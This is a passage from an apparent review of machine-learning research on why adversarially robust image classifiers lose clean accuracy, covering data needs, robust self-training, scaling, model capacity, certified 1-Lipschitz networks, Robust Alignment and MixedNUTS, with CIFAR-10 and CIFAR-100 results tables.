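The extra data needed also depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues analysed inputs whose numbers are all 1 or −1, much like black-and-white pixels. Rounding each number to the nearer of these two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. Adding a similar step to networks for MNIST greatly reduced the data they needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On an SVHN training set of more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

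*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a much more extreme case. For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 23 numbers. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, and an arbitrary function of them determines the label. The last is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A classifier that uses the tiny number is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier has to learn the label for each of 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On average, no learner can exceed a robust accuracy of about 50.6%, although a perfect robust rule exists. Labels in real images are not arbitrary, so this shows only how large the need for data can become.

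### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

Training on altered images with correct labels can make a network less accurate on ordinary ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a curve-fitting example. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a cubic spline, a very smooth curve, through the training points. With only a few points, the spline is nearly a straight line that follows the whole staircase fairly well. Training for robustness adds points just beside the existing ones, at the same height. The spline must then be flat around each training point, and because it must also stay smooth elsewhere, it strays far from the staircase where inputs are rare.

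The same thing can happen with two features. Suppose the correct output equals the first feature, the second is irrelevant, and the training data contain no information about either. Minimum-norm regression gives both a weight of 0. If the first feature has variance 1, the mean squared error is 1. Now suppose we add one correct example in which both features and the output equal 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 each. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error in the second. If the second feature has variance 10, the mean squared error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.75. A second example that distinguished the two features would reduce the error to zero.

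Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra examples cannot cause this harm if all directions in the data have the same variance, or if the examples together determine every weight. The harm should therefore disappear with enough data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images.

Unlabelled images can help too. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, works as follows:

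1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains why these labels are good enough in the staircase example. The standard model predicts ordinary inputs well, so its predictions can keep the robust curve close to the staircase where labelled points are missing. For linear regression without label noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method removes the trade-off, because its clean error is no higher than the standard model's and its robust error equals its clean error.

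The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s, and robust accuracy means accuracy against 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy with extra images | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
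| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images also helped the standard network, so the adversarially trained networks that had them should be compared with a standard network that had them too. With the extra images, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points, and the loss with TRADES fell from 11.2 to 6.7. More data reduced the loss but did not remove it, whereas in the linear theory it would.

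Training against some other changes to the image does not reduce clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and it reached 95.8% when they also used the unlabelled images.

More data does not seem to make standard training robust. In the table above, a standard network trained with 500,000 extra images had a robust accuracy of only 0.3%. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, reported that the robustness of standard networks fell and then rose to a high level as the training set grew. They argued that this robustness was real, but the networks' gradients almost vanished as it rose, which can make gradient-based attacks fail even when a network is not robust.

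### When more data hurts

Extra data can also make a robust model worse. Prach and Lampert report that Yifei Min, Lin Chen and Amin Karbasi showed this for a robust linear classifier on Gaussian data, whose test loss can rise with more examples or follow a double-descent curve. Raghunathan and colleagues write that a trade-off remains even with unlimited data if the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer. With a weaker attacker, they write, the gap in clean error between the robust and standard models first grows as data is added and then shrinks to zero.

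Doubling a small data set could therefore widen the gap even when a shortage of data caused the gap. But Min's group tested these trends only in simulations, and on CIFAR-10 the gap shrank as the training set grew.

### Generated images and scaling

Photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 are scarce, so researchers now generate most of their extra training images. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images that has 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy, compared with about 87.5% and 51.0% for ordinary adversarial training of the same design. Its clean accuracy is therefore 3.6 points below that of a standard network, instead of 8.5, although the generated images might also improve the standard network.

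Prach and Lampert measured how the amount of training data affects certified accuracy. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs cannot change by more than the input does. If the correct class leads every other by more than √2 × ε, the answer is certified, meaning that no change to the input within a Euclidean distance of ε can alter it. They set ε to 36/255, or about 0.14, and trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same.

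Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. More computation on the same images helped much less, and that gain levelled off. At 5 points per doubling, another million images would raise certified accuracy to about 84%, but the best comparable model cited, which used a million generated images and a carefully designed training procedure, reached 78.1%. The gains from adding data were therefore already shrinking, perhaps partly because generated images are less useful than real ones.

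Filling the gaps between training images would take far more data. Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the distance to the nearest training image falls as the data set grows, and estimated that CIFAR-10 varies in about 28 dimensions. Bringing the nearest image to within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Robust classifiers will have to learn patterns that carry over to new images, because the training set can't be counted on to contain very similar ones.

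A 2024 scaling study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues produced one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. They fitted curves relating robust accuracy to network size and to the quantity and quality of the training images. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert cite the study's conclusion that matching human performance with current techniques would take much more computation than training recent large language models.

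Bartoldson's group also asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small test they estimated that people would also score only about 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer showed their original class. If so, part of the remaining robust error comes from the perturbation budget of 8/255, and no amount of data would remove it. However, the 90% limit for networks is extrapolated far beyond the ones they trained. It is also a limit on robust accuracy, so we can't infer from it how much clean accuracy a network at that limit would lose.

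### Are the networks too small?

In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran argued that a rule that is both accurate and robust may have to be more complex than one that is only accurate. If the networks researchers train are too simple to represent the more complex rule, there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even with unlimited data.

In an invented example that illustrates the argument, each input has two large numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is their product. A third number equals 0.01 times the label. A linear classifier that uses the third number is always right without an attack, but an attacker who can change that number by 0.02 can flip its sign. The best linear classifier under attack uses the two large numbers and is right only 75% of the time, because no straight line separates their four combinations by label. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the product and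 be right every time, even under attack.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a more general law in 2021 about fitting noisy data. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples of d numbers each more closely than the true function does, which means that it fits some of the noise. Let L be the fastest rate at which its output changes with its input. If the inputs are spread out in a similar way to a high-dimensional Gaussian, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

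L ≥ √(nd/p)

A smooth fit, with L near 1, therefore needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 154 million, about 1,500 times the 103,000 that are enough to fit any labels. With the small Inception network's 1.65 million parameters, L would have to be about 10. These numbers are very rough because photographs are not spread out like a Gaussian. If d were 28 instead of 3,072, nd would be only 1.4 million, which is less than the small Inception network's parameter count. The law gives only a minimum size, so a network that meets it can still be fragile.

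*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes from theory of this kind that robust training needs both a lot of data and many parameters. But capacity doesn't seem to be the main limit for a training set of 50,000 images, because current networks can fit one robustly. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that labelled nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, with certificates up to a distance of 1, seven times their usual budget, though it did much worse on test images. Dong's group had earlier found that an ordinary network could fit even random labels under attack.

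Model size probably matters more once data are plentiful. When Prach and Lampert added generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, the improvements eventually faded. They expect larger networks to help if training sets grow by several orders of magnitude. The best scaling results came from using larger networks and more images together, so they don't separate the two effects.

Enlarging a model without adding data can even create a trade-off. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, argue that linear models with more parameters than examples can have a gap between accuracy and robustness however small the perturbation. This fits the example with two features, where many different weights fitted the data.

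*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) also suggests that robust training can work with few adjustable parameters. The experiment adapted a large pretrained image network to CIFAR-10. During adversarial training, the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Updating only 3.6% of the parameters gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them. But the frozen parameters were still part of the network, so this doesn't show that a small network would do as well. The parameters with the largest gradients also mattered for clean accuracy. Setting the top 5% to zero in an adversarially trained network reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8% and robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%.

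### One architecture, two results

Certified networks usually differ from standard ones in several ways, so their lower accuracy could come from their design. Prach and Lampert tested this by building one 1-Lipschitz network and changing only the loss. They divided the network's outputs by the outputs' standard deviation plus a number t before computing the loss. When t is zero, only the relative sizes of the outputs matter, so the loss can be just as low when the correct class's output leads the others by a tiny amount as when it leads by a lot. A larger t makes the loss favour the wide leads that a certificate requires.

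With t = 0, the network had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a certified accuracy of 0%. With t = 0.1, these were 76.8% and 61.7%. No value of t gave good results on both. The design can therefore reach good clean accuracy, and the loss of 16.4 points comes from training it to learn wide leads from the available data.

Robust networks are less accurate partly because they can't use faint patterns. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 directions. The 2,560 directions with the least variance contain only 2% of the total variance, but a standard network reached 85% accuracy using them alone. A 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy on the same directions was no better than guessing. This supports the view that photographs contain useful but fragile patterns.

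However, a standard network that used only the first 512 directions still reached 91% accuracy, compared with 94% for one that used all of them. Losing the faint directions therefore lowers accuracy by only about 3 points, whereas the certified network lost 16.4. Some of the remaining loss could come from fragile patterns within the first 512 directions. The rest must have another cause, such as the larger amount of data that robust learning needs.

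The training method matters as well. On RobustBench's Euclidean leaderboard for CIFAR-10, where the perturbation budget is 0.5, robust models lose about 4 points of clean accuracy on average. The certified network lost four times as much at less than a third of that budget, so obtaining a certificate with current methods greatly reduces accuracy.

### Margins and Robust Alignment

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary farther from some images than the budget requires, which leaves less room for images of other classes. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a 2022 method, tries to reduce these excessive margins. It moves each attacked image farther in the same direction, beyond the budget, and trains the robust network to give the new image the same label as a standard network does. This discourages the robust network from extending the original label too far.

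*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-100 had 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% for ordinary adversarial training. HAT raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, so here it mostly shifted the balance between the two.

*Robust Alignment* starts from an experiment on images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues selected CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed robustness, and a suitably small attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This agrees with the earlier finding that fitting hard examples less firmly can help.

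Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for the images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, and attacks both. The network's output on a blend of the two attacked copies must match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies. They intend this to make the network's internal features change gradually as an attack grows, while the predicted class stays the same.

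The table shows clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy under AutoAttack after it, averaged over three runs at a maximum-norm budget.

| Data and network | Adversarial training | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
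| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 17.9% |

The method improved both accuracies with ResNet-18, so ordinary adversarial training was not getting the best possible result from the data and network. But the gains were small. Bunzel lists a standard accuracy of 93.0% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the method recovered only about 0.8 points of the 10.1 lost. With the larger network, the method hardly changed clean accuracy, whereas 20 million generated images raised it by about 5 points.

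### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, recovers much more clean accuracy by averaging the predicted probabilities of two already trained networks, one standard and one robust. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS relies on this difference and adjusts the robust network's outputs to exaggerate it before averaging.

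Suppose the robust network gets 70% of the weight. If its top class leads by more than 43 percentage points, the standard network cannot change the answer, even if it gives another class a probability of 100%, because 0.7 × 0.43 is slightly more than 0.3. Fooling only the standard network on such an image therefore doesn't help an attacker. When the robust network is less certain, the standard network can correct its mistakes, which helps on clean images.

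According to Bunzel, MixedNUTS has the smallest loss of clean accuracy among the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 95.2%, 4.3 points below the best standard model and about 0.1 points below the standard network he matched it with. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy at about 70%, a few points below the most robust single network. A robust accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10 does not require a large loss of clean accuracy, at least for a system with two networks. But the standard network in the mixture may be more accurate on its own than the one Bunzel used for comparison, which would make the true loss larger than 0.1 points.

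The mixture also doesn't solve the shortage of robust patterns. When the robust network is unsure about an image, the correct answer often comes from the standard network, whose answer an attacker can easily change. These images probably include many of the atypical ones, on which Xu's adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of about 10%.
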